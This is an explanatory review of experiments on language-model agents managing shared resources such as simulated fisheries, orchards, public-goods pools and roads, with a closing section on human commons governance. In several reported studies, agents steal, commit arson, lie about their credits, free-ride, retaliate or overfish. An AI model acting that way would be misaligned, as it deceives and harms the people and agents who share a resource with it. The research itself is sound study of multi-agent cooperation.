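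Eom and Khandwekar translated the persona together with the conversation, and they note that "headstrong" may read as weaker or stronger in Korean. This can't be the whole explanation, because agreement also rose from 11.1% in English to 50% in Korean in runs with no persona and no urgent seller. Those runs still included a translated sentence giving each agent its target price, and the model may treat the Korean term for "target price" as more negotiable. If so, a ministry could remove much of the difference by stating explicitly whether a figure is a hope or a limit.

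A better test would vary the language of the instructions separately from the language of the conversation, and would include pairs whose two sides have instructions in different languages. Eom and Khandwekar propose both. Both sides had the same language in every language experiment described here, including Sinha and colleagues' study, which always paired different models. The systems at the lake might well have instructions in two languages and negotiate in a third.

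These results are not evidence of how Koreans, Gujaratis or Vietnamese people negotiate. Sinha and colleagues and Eom and Khandwekar both warn against this reading, and the Korean-speaking agents were also negotiating over American goods in dollars. It is also too easy to find a cultural explanation for any result. In their main text, Huynh and colleagues report that models defect more in the prisoner's dilemma when prompted in Vietnamese, and suggest that this may reflect cultural patterns in the training data. But in the appendix, they report that Vietnamese prompts produced the most unconditional cooperation and English prompts the most defection, and attribute this to the community-oriented norms associated with Vietnamese.

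## Whether language-model agents can keep a shared resource alive

Two AI systems with the same instructions, language and underlying model can still deplete a shared lake. Most experiments on language models and shared resources test this simple case, in which every agent runs on the same model. Differences in training can't explain such a group's failures, so its results are a baseline for mixed groups. If copies of one model deplete the lake half the time and a mixed group does too, mixing models may not be causing any additional failures.

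### Five fishermen and a year of fishing

The best-known test is GovSim, the simulation by Piatti and colleagues on which the two-region lake is based. Each month has four steps:

1. Each agent privately decides how much to catch, and all the catches happen at once.
2. Everyone learns what the others caught.
3. The agents discuss whatever they like.
4. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than five tons are left, the lake collapses for good.

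A run lasts at most 12 months, and the survival rate is the share of runs that last all 12. Two other scenarios, a pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic. The instructions explain the rules without urging the agents to be generous or greedy.

The task has a simple solution, in which each of the five agents takes 10 tons a month, or 120 tons over the year. *Kant-Q* (2026) reports the same solution from a standard planning algorithm run on a copy of the lake. Yet most of the fifteen models never kept a resource alive for the full year. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, with 8 of 15 runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 7 and GPT-4 Turbo with 6. Several models emptied the resource in the first month.

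These models date from 2024 or earlier, and many seem to have failed at the arithmetic. When Piatti and colleagues asked the models to choose a catch without a group, the models chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. Among the four most successful models, agents overused the resource about 22% more when they couldn't talk to each other.

A hint based on the question "what if everyone did this?" helped even more. Piatti and colleagues added a warning to each agent's memory that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. Groups then survived four months longer on average. But the warning included the calculated limit, so the improvement may have come from the number rather than the moral question.

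The cooperation that did emerge was fragile. When a profit-seeking newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents after they had three months to settle on a limit, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, and the average catch per agent fell by almost half.

### Newer models and harder lakes

Other researchers have rerun GovSim with later models. Curvo, Dragomir and Torpes (2025) used DeepSeek-V3 in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight models from 2025 and 2026, with five runs each, in a harsher version of the fishery. Each agent needs seven units of fish per round, from its catch or its savings, and an agent that falls short is permanently removed.

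When the lake could hold 100 units throughout, the sustainable catch was 50, more than the 35 that the five agents needed. With discussion but no formal rules, 72.5% of runs lasted all 12 rounds with at least one agent left, and 52.5% lasted without anyone starving. This looks better than Piatti and colleagues' 2024 results, but the comparison is loose. Their figures include the pasture and the river, which were harder than the lake, and an agent told that it needs seven units has a hint to catch a moderate amount. On the other hand, several of Rehm's models were small, such as GPT-5.4 Nano, so stronger models may do better.

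Most of this success disappeared under scarcity. When the lake's capacity gradually fell to 65, only 5% of runs ended without starvation. When it fell to 56, the sustainable catch was 28, too little for five agents, and in every run without formal rules, the agents lost the lake or at least one of them starved.

Rehm also let agents write laws as short programs and vote on them. In the lake that stayed at 100, this raised the share of runs without starvation to 75%, though the improvement is not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. In the worst lake, it made almost no difference. Agents there could have saved the group by removing a member early, and they often proposed this. But across all three lakes, only 1.6% of laws passed when the preview shown to voters named a victim. Rehm then varied what voters saw of one such law. It passed 8% of the time when the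 preview named the agent to be removed, and 55% of the time when the removal would come later and the preview named nobody. Two regions might likewise find it easier to agree on a rule for whose fishery closes in a bad year before they know whose it will be.

In the worst lake, a reserve of 100 units that the agents could distribute by law raised the proportion of runs without starvation from 2.5% to 27.5%. Letting the models reason at length had an equally large effect. But every group that avoided starvation with longer reasoning had removed at least one member, while ten of the eleven that avoided it with a reserve kept all five.

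Equal power also makes a commons easier to manage. In Borah's *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four agents share a pool worth $120 that doubles after each round. GPT-5, o3 and three older models kept the pool alive in every run when all four agents had the same powers. But the agents had little incentive to take money. For every $3 an agent takes, it gains one point but loses 0.75 points because all four share whatever remains. The group scores highest by taking nothing.

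Borah then let one agent move last, see what the others had taken, and take any amount. Across these five models and o4-mini, the average survival rate fell from 90% to 23%, and GPT-5 went from surviving every run to surviving none. A region with much faster boats could put its neighbour in a similar position, even if both used the same model.

### A lake whose rules the agents must discover

Agents in GovSim are told how fast the fish reproduce, but managers of real fisheries have to estimate it. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, hid this rate from the agents. Each agent plays a villager who chooses a fishing effort between 0 and 1, needs a fixed amount of fish per day and dies if its balance drops below zero. It sees the other villagers' effort and earnings but isn't given a formula that connects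 them.

If *R* fish remain after the catch, the lake gains *r* × *R* × (1 − *R*/*K*) fish, where *K* is its capacity and *r* its growth rate. Growth is fastest when the lake holds half its capacity of fish. With a capacity of 300 and 150 fish remaining, the scarce lake (*r* = 0.2) gains 15 fish per round and the rich one (*r* = 0.6) gains 45.

After fishing, villagers can reduce an offender's earnings as punishment and imitate whoever is doing well. Finally, each proposes a rule for the village and votes, and the winning rule appears in everyone's next prompt. The design draws on Elinor Ostrom's principles for governing a commons. Villagers start with either an altruistic motto, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", or a selfish one, such as "Take as much as you can before others do". A run stops after 50 rounds, or earlier if the lake collapses or anyone dies.

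In the scarce lake, the larger models lasted longer with altruistic mottos, while the smaller ones failed early with either kind of motto. Few of the differences between individual models were statistically clear. In the rich lake, DeepSeek-R1 often reached round 50 and lasted significantly longer than every other model. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o typically lasted about 30 rounds. Altruism could be harmful there, because some villages of smaller models fished too little and starved.

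DeepSeek-R1 may have done better because its village lowered its recommended effort sooner. In the published example, both DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o began by recommending full effort. DeepSeek-R1's village had cut this to 0.6 by round 10, and later raised it slightly and added support for poor villagers. GPT-4o's village did not reach 0.6 until round 30. Gupta and colleagues describe GPT-4o's targets as essentially unchanged, but in this example they fell slowly.

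Removing voting, imitation or both from three of the models showed that voting mattered more than imitation. Villages with neither lasted 16 rounds on average, those with only imitation 18, and those with only voting 27. The published averages imply about 23 rounds for villages with both. Imitation probably did harm because the richest villager in the short run may be the one overfishing.

### Cooperation without adaptation

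Copies of one model can also succeed by habit. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) examined this in 3,950 games with five recent models. In each game, six players start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, they keep what they have left; otherwise, a catastrophe destroys it all with a known probability *p*.

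If the players split the target equally, each contributes 20 and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each can expect to keep 40 × (1 − *p*). Reaching the target is therefore better for the group only if the risk *p* is above 50%.

Four of the five models contributed about 20 units per player at every risk from 10% to 100%. Every model except GPT-5.6 Luna also contributed when the risk was zero and contributing could not help anyone. Luna switched to its usual 20 units as soon as there was any risk. "Cooperation without adaptation" means that the models contribute, but the amount hardly depends on the risk. Human groups in an earlier experiment with the same rules reached the target in half of their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

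In separate questions, three of the models mostly identified which strategy paid more at a given risk, yet they kept contributing the same amount, so misjudging the payoffs doesn't fully explain the habit. Most models also still contributed at zero risk after Huynh and colleagues removed moral wording from the prompt, so that wording wasn't the main cause either. Telling the agents that only their own cash mattered had a much larger effect. Claude Haiku 4.5's contribution at zero risk fell from 21 units to almost nothing, although Grok 4.20 still contributed 37.

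Success rates alone did not show how much players contributed. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.20 both reached the target in every game, but Grok's players contributed far more than they needed to. Qwen3-235B's players usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, so their groups reached the target in only 2% of games.

The same problem could arise at the lake, although a fishery differs from a pool with a target. Two systems that always take 25 fish look cooperative while the lake is full, but they would soon empty it after a hard winter. A test that always starts with a full lake and has no bad years would not reveal this.

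### Reasoning and free-riding

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that more reasoning can make cooperation worse. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, the agents chose between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and one without sanctions. Each agent then had 20 tokens, and the game multiplied a group's contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among its members. With all seven in one group, an agent got back only about 0.23 tokens for each one it contributed.

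OpenAI's o1-mini, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, contributed five tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions, while the four conventional models never contributed that little. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than people in a similar experiment, but it relied on rewards, while people mostly used punishment.

The other reasoning models fit the title less well. A medium-effort version of o3-mini never contributed that little, but it gave only 11 tokens on average. Two more reasoning models often free-rode, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could afford to run each only once.

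The link between reasoning and selfishness is weaker in later models. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that newer models nearly always defected in one-off dilemmas, whether or not they reasoned at length. Only GPT-4o, an older model, often cooperated. However, the prompt told these agents to maximise their own points, whereas Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave theirs no explicit goal, so the newer models may have defected partly because they were following instructions.

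In Rehm's fishery, longer reasoning helped groups survive. The game probably explains much of the difference. A player who calculates correctly in a one-off public goods game finds that free-riding gives the higher payoff, whereas an agent fishing a lake finds that overfishing also reduces its own future catch. With many fleets, each bears only a small part of that loss, so overfishing becomes tempting again.

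### Contracts, mediators and repeated play

If capable agents follow incentives, one response is to change the incentives. Tewolde and colleagues compared several ways of doing this in four social dilemmas, pairing models both with different models and with copies of themselves. On their scoring scale, 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | What it adds to the game | Average score |
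|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.07 |
| Reputation | New partners each round, with records of past play | 0.23 to 0.32 |
| Repetition | The same partners meet again | 0.59 |
| Mediation | Players may let a mediator with a published plan decide for them | 0.70 |
| Contracts | Players agree on payments that depend on their actions | 0.80 |

A contract can be very simple. The study's prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as the one Kundu and colleagues used. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose both players agree that anyone who defects gives the other 2 points. A lone defector now gets 1 point and its partner gets 2, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does.

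In theory, all of these mechanisms can sustain full cooperation, so the differences in their results reflect how well the models used them. Under the reputation mechanism, models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users switching to whichever models earned most. Scores for repetition, mediation and contracts then rose to at least 0.99, which suggests that these mechanisms would keep working when selfish agents compete.

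Each of these games has an obvious cooperative outcome, so the agents mainly need protection against cheating. At the lake, a contract could set a fine for any fleet that exceeds its quota, if someone could enforce the fine. But the regions would first have to agree on the quotas, and systems with different rules of fairness might still fail to agree.

### Payoffs supplied by the experimenter

Anagnou and Salge (2026) object in *In Search of Machine Normativity* that multi-agent experiments of this kind reveal little about the norms models would develop on their own. The experimenter supplies the world and something for the agents to care about, such as points, so the payoffs largely determine the outcome. They concede that many laboratory experiments with people do the same. But researchers already know a lot about what people care about outside the laboratory, and very little about what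 models would treat as important without a score.

Under one proposal, a behaviour must pass three tests to count as a norm. The agents' behaviour must become more alike, this must depend on their ability to reward or punish each other, and repeated runs under similar conditions must be able to settle on different behaviour. If every successful GovSim group settled on 10 tons per agent, that behaviour would fail the last test, because dividing the lake's sustainable catch equally already gives that number. Two regions that could settle on either 25 tons each or a split of 30 and 20 might pass it.

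The objection applies most directly to CoopEval, where agents were told to maximise their points. That matters little for the study's purpose, which was to find mechanisms that work even with selfish agents. The objection is less convincing as an explanation for differences between models, since o1-mini and Llama-3.3-70B faced the same payoffs and behaved very differently. Most of the models that Huynh and colleagues tested even paid when the payoffs gave them no reason to. Such behaviour presumably comes from training, which Anagnou and Salge want researchers to study. Yet one sentence about cash removed most of these payments, so agents that behave one way in a game may behave differently under a ministry's instructions.

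A ministry would probably give its system several goals, such as protecting fishing villages and staying on good terms with the neighbour, without assigning points to any of them. The mottos that Gupta and colleagues gave their villagers resemble such instructions more than a table of points does, though the experimenters still imposed the threat of starvation. In their rich lake, the choice of model accounted for 28% of the variation in survival time, and the mix of altruistic and selfish mottos for only 2%.

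## What happens when different models share one environment

If the two regions buy their systems separately, two different models will probably manage the lake. Researchers can test whether mixing models does harm by comparing how agents behave alongside different models with how they behave alongside copies of themselves.

### Fifteen days in five worlds

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) compared single-model and mixed-model groups of agents in five simulated worlds over 15 days. Each world had ten agents, with the same ten roles and the same rules. In four worlds, all ten agents ran on one model. The fifth had two Claude agents, two GPT-5 Mini agents, three Grok agents and three Gemini agents.

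Agents constantly lose energy and die if they run out. Recharging costs credits, which agents earn by presenting their achievements to the others for a vote, though they can also ask for credits or steal them. Agents can propose laws, which pass if 70% of all agents agree. Punching, theft and arson are against the rules, but the software allows all three.

| Model | Alive after 15 days in its own world | Violations per 100 actions, own world | Violations per 100 actions, mixed world |
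|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Three of the ten agents in the mixed world survived. If each agent had fared as its model did elsewhere, five would have survived, two Claude and three Gemini. The two extra deaths are weak evidence that mixing models is harmful, because there were only ten agents.

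The mixed world also had the most voting and the least agreement. Close to 55% of votes were in favour, and Akkil and colleagues describe anything below that level as gridlock. In the Claude world, 98% were in favour, which they regard as rubber-stamping. The mixed world still added 15 articles to its constitution, compared with 32 in the Claude world and 12 in the Gemini world.

### Restraint and retaliation

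The largest changes were drops in violations. The three Grok agents committed 10 violations in 2,277 actions, compared with about 105 at the rate of the all-Grok world. The Gemini agents committed 219, nearly 60 fewer than at their single-model rate. Violations rose slightly for Claude and GPT-5 Mini. The two Claude agents committed three in 8,168 actions instead of none, and GPT-5 Mini's total was about one higher than at its single-model rate.

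*Emergence World*, Emergence AI's blog post about the same study, emphasizes Claude and concludes that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers. But all three of Claude's violations came from one agent, Kade, after Flora, a Gemini agent, had burned down Kade's home twice and the public library twice. Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. That looks more like retaliation against Flora than the adoption of a new norm, which should also have changed how Kade treated other agents.

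The numbers are also too small to show much. Kade's counterpart in the Claude world committed no violations in 1,826 actions. At Kade's rate in the mixed world, the expected number is about 1.3, so zero could easily be luck. The clean record of all ten Claude agents in their own world is stronger evidence of a change, but none of them lived alongside an agent that committed arson.

The Claude agents may even have been more honest in the mixed world than in the Claude world. Akkil and colleagues checked agents' claims against the record of credits. In the Claude world, they confirmed 18 cases of agents begging for credits while still holding some, more than in any other world. They confirmed no lies by the two Claude agents in the mixed world. However, the 18 cases come from only a few episodes, because a plea sent to five agents counts as five cases.

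Akkil and colleagues suggest that the Grok agents calmed down because a mostly law-abiding population restrained them. A lack of retaliation may be a simpler part of the explanation. Violence in the Grok world spread by retaliation, starting on the first day, when one agent punched another and was punched back within a minute. An agent surrounded by others that don't hit back gets into fewer fights, whatever norms it has absorbed.

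Roles could also explain part of the drop. In the mixed world, Gemini had the roles of conflict mediator and resource strategist. The mediator's instructions call for "productive conflict" and list physical confrontation among the methods. In the Grok world, Grok agents in those two roles were among the first to fight. Comparing the three mixed-world Grok agents with the same three characters in the Grok world would remove this difference.

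Emergence AI ran each world several times and published figures from one representative run of each. It reports the same broad outcome each time, with different numbers. All four models were cheaper versions rather than their developers' best. The blog post gives 352 crimes for the mixed world, while the paper gives 237. The paper also gives the number of Flora's fires as 28 in one place and 56 in another. Errors of that size would not change the direction of the Grok result, but Claude's three violations are much too few to support a conclusion about contamination.

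### One heavy fisher in a group of five

Curvo and colleagues tested mixed groups in the GovSim fishery, which, unlike Emergence World, has a fish stock that agents can exhaust. Groups made up only of DeepSeek-V3 agents sustained the stock for all 12 months in every run, while groups of only GPT-4o Mini agents emptied the lake in the first month, with each agent taking 20 tons.

| Group | Average survival in months |
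|---|---|
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o Mini | 12 |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o Mini | 6.3 |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o Mini | 1 |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o Mini | 1.3 |
| 4 GPT-4 Turbo, 1 GPT-4o Mini | 3.7 |

The agents can't talk until after the first catch, so the stock they can then try to preserve depends largely on how many of them fish heavily. If DeepSeek agents take 10 tons each and GPT-4o Mini agents take 20, the second month starts with 80 tons with one GPT-4o Mini agent, 60 with two, 40 with three and 20 with four.

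In groups with a DeepSeek majority, GPT-4o Mini cut its catch after the first discussion. Curvo and colleagues take this as evidence that a stronger model can influence a weaker one. They may be right, but the all-GPT-4o Mini groups had emptied the lake before their first discussion, so nobody knows whether GPT-4o Mini would also have cut back after talking to copies of itself.

The last row of the table is the most worrying for a buyer. GPT-4 Turbo matched DeepSeek-V3's perfect record in groups of its own copies, yet adding one GPT-4o Mini agent was enough to make its groups fail. A likely explanation is that the agents kept taking 10 tons each after the stock had fallen to 80, which would empty the lake in the fourth month, close to the observed average. The DeepSeek agents took less than usual when the stock was low. Each group was run only a few times. Testing each model only with its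 own copies would not have revealed this difference, because copies of either model never let the stock fall far.

Huynh and colleagues found a similar weakness when they ran 1,500 rounds of their shared-target game with two models in the same group. Six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target, but when a Qwen3-235B agent replaced one of them, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games. The Gemini agents had contributed exactly their share, which left no surplus to cover the last payment that Qwen tended to skip.

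Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok 4.20 could tolerate the same partner because they contribute more than they need to. One Grok agent was enough to save most groups with five Qwen agents. The extra contributions are wasteful when all the agents are copies of one model, but they provide a safety margin in mixed groups. The lake could have a similar margin if the regions aimed for 45 fish a season instead of 50. Either fleet could then exceed its share by five fish without shrinking a full stock.

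A margin can also lead other agents to contribute less. Next to five Grok agents, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed 10.5 units instead of its usual 20. Huynh and colleagues then simulated agents copying whichever model earned more. In a population of six, this favoured Qwen, because the agent that contributes least in a group always earns the most in that group. At a 90% risk of catastrophe, groups chosen this way reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for models picked at random. In larger populations, imitation favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. Two regions resemble the small population if each judges its system by whether it catches more fish than the other's.

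### A clean river and an empty orchard

Newer models have the same difficulty. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) put five of them in one game: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and the Chinese models DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. The agents could not communicate and saw only their own scores, but they kept notes from one round to the next.

In the first game, agents earn points by eating apples from a shared orchard, and a picked tree regrows only while other apples remain nearby. No team kept the orchard alive for a full round, but teams of five Claude agents made it last much longer than any other team did. The mixed team stripped it as quickly as teams of the other four models did. In the mixed team, Claude soon stopped leaving apples to regrow and wrote in one note, "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile. Eat fast."

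In the second game, apples grow only if someone cleans a river. Claude kept cleaning and did a growing share of the work, while DeepSeek and Qwen almost stopped. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's. But the models that cleaned the least gained the most, and Claude earned far less than it did on a team of its own copies.

One cooperative agent could therefore provide a public good but couldn't protect a commons. Clean water helps the apples grow no matter who cleaned it, and idle agents don't undo the work. But if one agent leaves an apple on the tree, any of the other four can eat it. A region that limits its fishing while its neighbour doesn't has the same problem as Claude in the orchard. Each game was run with only three random set-ups, so the size of these effects is uncertain, but the reason for the difference applies beyond these games.

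Some mixed groups fail to agree even when no agent would lose anything by agreeing. In *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026), groups of ten small models tried to settle on a common label. In one mixed group, every run under three different rules for who interacts with whom ended with the eight Qwen and TinyLlama agents using "sol" and the two Yi agents using "vel". Yi agents were able to coordinate with each other, since groups of only Yi agents reached agreement in all 18 settings tested under one of those rules.

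### When every agent does the same thing

Giving everyone the same model can cause problems too, because identical agents make the same choice at the same moment. Anthropic asked a group of agents to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, each set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000.

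Anthropic attributes the flooded queue to how little its agents vary. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their copy of a project the same name. However, Anthropic reports no mixed group for comparison in the queue experiment, and different models might have flooded the queue too, because any agent that expects a rush has a reason to join it. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude.

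A traffic experiment isolates the effect of sameness better. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 copies of GPT-5.4 Mini choose between two roads every day. If *n* of the *N* drivers choose a road, the trip takes

20 + 80 × *n*/*N* minutes

In an experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, agents chose between two roads, and an equal split would have given everyone a 60-minute trip. When a daily message named the road that had been emptier the day before, trips averaged 64 minutes. The researchers then added a sentence warning that many drivers might switch to that road. About 96% of the agents chose the other road, and the average rose to 95 minutes. Any one agent on the crowded road could have saved over an hour by switching alone.

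Groups of people who got the same message and warning averaged 62 minutes per trip. Some people consistently took the recommended road and others consistently avoided it, which probably helped balance the traffic. Varying the agents' information had a similar effect. In groups of 20 agents, trips took 71 minutes when everyone received only the previous day's travel times and 95 minutes when everyone received the warning. When five agents received the warning and the other 15 received the travel times, trips took 65 minutes.

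Uniform agents can also be easy to exploit. When 15 agents shared the roads with five people, the people learned to use the road the agents avoided and averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80. If most fleets on a larger lake ran on one model, a fleet with a different system could do well by going wherever the others didn't.

Using models from different companies does not guarantee different behaviour, though. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), also by Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, nine agents each had one job left to submit. One server had room for six jobs and the other for two, so the group could finish eight. After the agents saw a record showing that the larger server was working again, nearly all of them chose it. They finished six and left the smaller server idle. This happened with two OpenAI models and two Anthropic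 models, so a mixture of those four would presumably have done no better.

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite made the opposite error, sending most of its requests to the smaller server. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) also found little difference between developers' models in a different resource game, where 92% of Claude agents, 95% of Nova agents and all Llama agents followed the same cooperative pattern.

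Giving each agent something different to act on is an easier remedy than mixing models. When the researchers put a different random number in each agent's prompt, without saying what it was for, GPT-6.1 Sol's groups finished 7.25 jobs on average instead of 6. Giving all nine agents the same number lowered the average to 5.12, because the whole group still tended to move together. Gemini also improved with different numbers, but Claude Haiku 5.5 agents kept crowding the larger server regardless of their numbers.

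### Models tuned to different nations

No published experiment appears to have tested models tuned to different countries' norms managing one commons. Curvo and colleagues came close by translating the GovSim instructions into Japanese, reasoning that a language associated with collectivism might encourage cooperation. They found no significant difference. DeepSeek-V3 still lasted 12 months, GPT-4o lasted 11 instead of 12, and GPT-4o Mini still lasted one.

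Survival times do not show some of the changes, however. DeepSeek's average catch per agent over the year fell from 119 tons to 86, while GPT-4o's rose from 71 to 87. Neither model had special training in Japanese, all agents in a group used the same language, and no native speaker checked the translation. The test therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if a Japanese system shared a lake with a foreign one.

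The mixed orchard included American and Chinese models, but their behaviour did not divide by country. GPT-6 Sol, an American model, stripped the orchard early when it shared it only with its own copies, as the Chinese models did. Hammond and colleagues trained two cars on different national driving conventions, and the cars got in each other's way, but careless driving does not deplete a road. Zhang and colleagues trained agents on national survey answers and had them negotiate over statements of values, but the agents had no shared resource to harvest.

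Researchers could run the missing experiment without much difficulty. They could train two copies of one model, each on a different country's fishing rules, then pair each copy with a partner trained on the same rules and with one trained on the other country's. Some runs should start with half the fish already gone. If the mixed pairs wiped out the fish more often than either matched pair, the difference in rules would be the likely cause, because the underlying model would be the same.

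## How human institutions govern a commons when norms differ

Governments and villages with different rules have long shared fisheries, forests and rivers, though nobody has yet put AI systems trained on different national rules in charge of the same fishery. The human record is mixed. Some irrigation communities in New Mexico still divide water under agreements more than a century old. The governments that share north-east Atlantic mackerel have together caught more than their scientific advisers recommended every year since 2010.

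### Ostrom's eight principles

Until the 1980s, many scholars believed that people who share a resource would ruin it unless a government took control or somebody owned it. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared commons that the users managed themselves. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she concluded that the lasting ones had no specific rule in common, such as a closed season, but did share eight general features. At the lake, they would work like this:

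1. Boundaries are clear. The regions need a register of boats and a map of the waters, or newcomers will take whatever the members leave.
2. Rules fit local conditions, and users benefit in proportion to what they put in. This takes knowledge of the stock and of who pays for its upkeep. It prevents a quota that suits a full lake from emptying a poor one, and it keeps one region from paying for the other's fish.
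3. Most people affected by the rules can help change them. Fishers notice early when a rule has stopped working, and a rule they helped write is less likely to meet quiet resistance.
4. Monitors watch the catch and the stock, and answer to the users. They need landing records and surveys. Monitoring exposes cheats and also reassures honest fleets that they are not the only ones holding back.
5. Sanctions start small and grow with the seriousness or repetition of the offence. This takes a record of past breaches. It keeps a single mistake from starting a feud.
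6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply. Whoever decides must know which rule each side thought it was following, as well as what each side caught. Otherwise, the fleets will settle matters by retaliating.
7. Outside authorities respect the users' right to make their own rules. The users need to know where that right ends, or a distant ministry may cancel an arrangement that works.
8. Large systems have several layers. Each layer needs reports from the one below, so that a village can't solve its own shortage by passing it downstream.

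Monitoring and sanctions only help once there is a rule to enforce. If one region divides fish by need and another by past use, a monitor with a perfect record of every catch still won't know which fleet to fine. Reaching a common rule depends mostly on fair burdens, participation and dispute resolution.

### Evidence from 77 cases

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, tested the design principles against two decades of later research. They rated how well 91 studies supported the principles, and coded 77 cases for whether management had succeeded and whether each principle was present. They split each of three principles into two parts. Few case descriptions covered every principle, so the totals differ from row to row.

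| Principle | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around users | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Rules fit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Benefits in proportion to costs | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users help change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Monitors present | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| Monitors answer to users | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
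| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Cheap dispute resolution | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| Right to organise respected | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Nested layers | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Every association was statistically significant except the one for nested layers, which narrowly missed the usual threshold. The strongest association was with whom the monitors answer to. In one Nepalese forest, the users hired two guards, paid them and supervised their work. In another, local authorities paid the guards, the users had no such control over them, and overharvesting was becoming a problem.

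A region that adopted the whole list shouldn't expect success rates like these. A well-run village probably follows several principles at once, so the success rate for each partly reflects the effects of the others. The condition of a commons can also affect which principles its users follow, since users of a thriving commons can better afford guards and meetings. Cox and colleagues cite a study of 95 Indian forests in which guarded forests were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards after a forest had deteriorated.

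### Do the principles depend on shared norms?

Critics have argued that Ostrom's successful cases were small communities whose members already agreed on most things. Singleton and Taylor, for example, thought her cases all involved a community of people who were vulnerable to each other. On this view, such a community will invent its own monitoring and fines, but copying these won't turn strangers into a community. Other critics doubt that lessons from villages apply to international problems. Cox and colleagues could not test whether they do because they had analysed only commons run by communities.

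*The contested role of heterogeneity in collective action* (Varughese and Ostrom, 2001) studied 18 forest user groups in Nepal and found that differences among members did not strongly predict how much they cooperated. Good institutions could overcome the differences, provided that the people who controlled the rules stood to gain from improving them. A later Nepalese study, *Institutions and collective action*, also found no clear-cut effect. But *Heterogeneity and Common Pool Resources*, which covers 54 forest communities in northern India, found that very large differences in wealth could reduce cooperation.

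The Indian study measured differences in wealth, social identity and interest in the forest, and the later Nepalese study measured economic and social inequality. A rich and a poor villager may still agree on what counts as stealing wood. Two AI systems with different rules about who owns the wood are a harder case, and these studies provide little evidence about it.

The New Mexico irrigation communities offer more direct help. They took disputes with their neighbours to territorial courts, and those rulings became the agreements they still use. Within some communities, members receive water in proportion to their land, which also determines how much maintenance they owe, but when water is scarce, everyone first gets enough to survive. The two regions could similarly divide the 50 fish from a full lake by past use and put need first whenever the stock falls below 80. Neither would have to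 give up its principle, but they would need to trust the same fish count.

### The mackerel dispute

Mackerel swim through the waters of the EU, the UK, Norway, Iceland, the Faroe Islands and Greenland, which count as six coastal states. Russian ships catch them too, mostly in international waters. All of these parties have access to the same science from the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), but they have never all agreed on how to share the fish.

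The dispute began when mackerel spread north and west. Iceland's catch rose from 363 tonnes in 2005 to 112,286 tonnes in 2008, according to ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025). The waters from the Norwegian Sea to Greenland supplied about 10% of the total catch in 2006 and 49% in 2014.

One possible principle gives each state a share based on how much of the stock lives in its waters. This appeals to a country whose waters have filled with mackerel, but the fish migrate, so that amount depends on the season and may change within a decade. The rival principle, historical catch, protects ports that built their fleets around mackerel. The EU industry relies on it. FiskerForum reported that the industry's association complained that a deal without the EU ignored "genuine, sustainable track records".

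Parties that divide a catch by historical share must first agree on which years count. Iceland took almost none of the catch from 1998 to 2005 but about 14% from 2008 to 2024, according to ICES figures. The principle also rewards heavy fishing now, because today's catch becomes part of the record used to set later shares.

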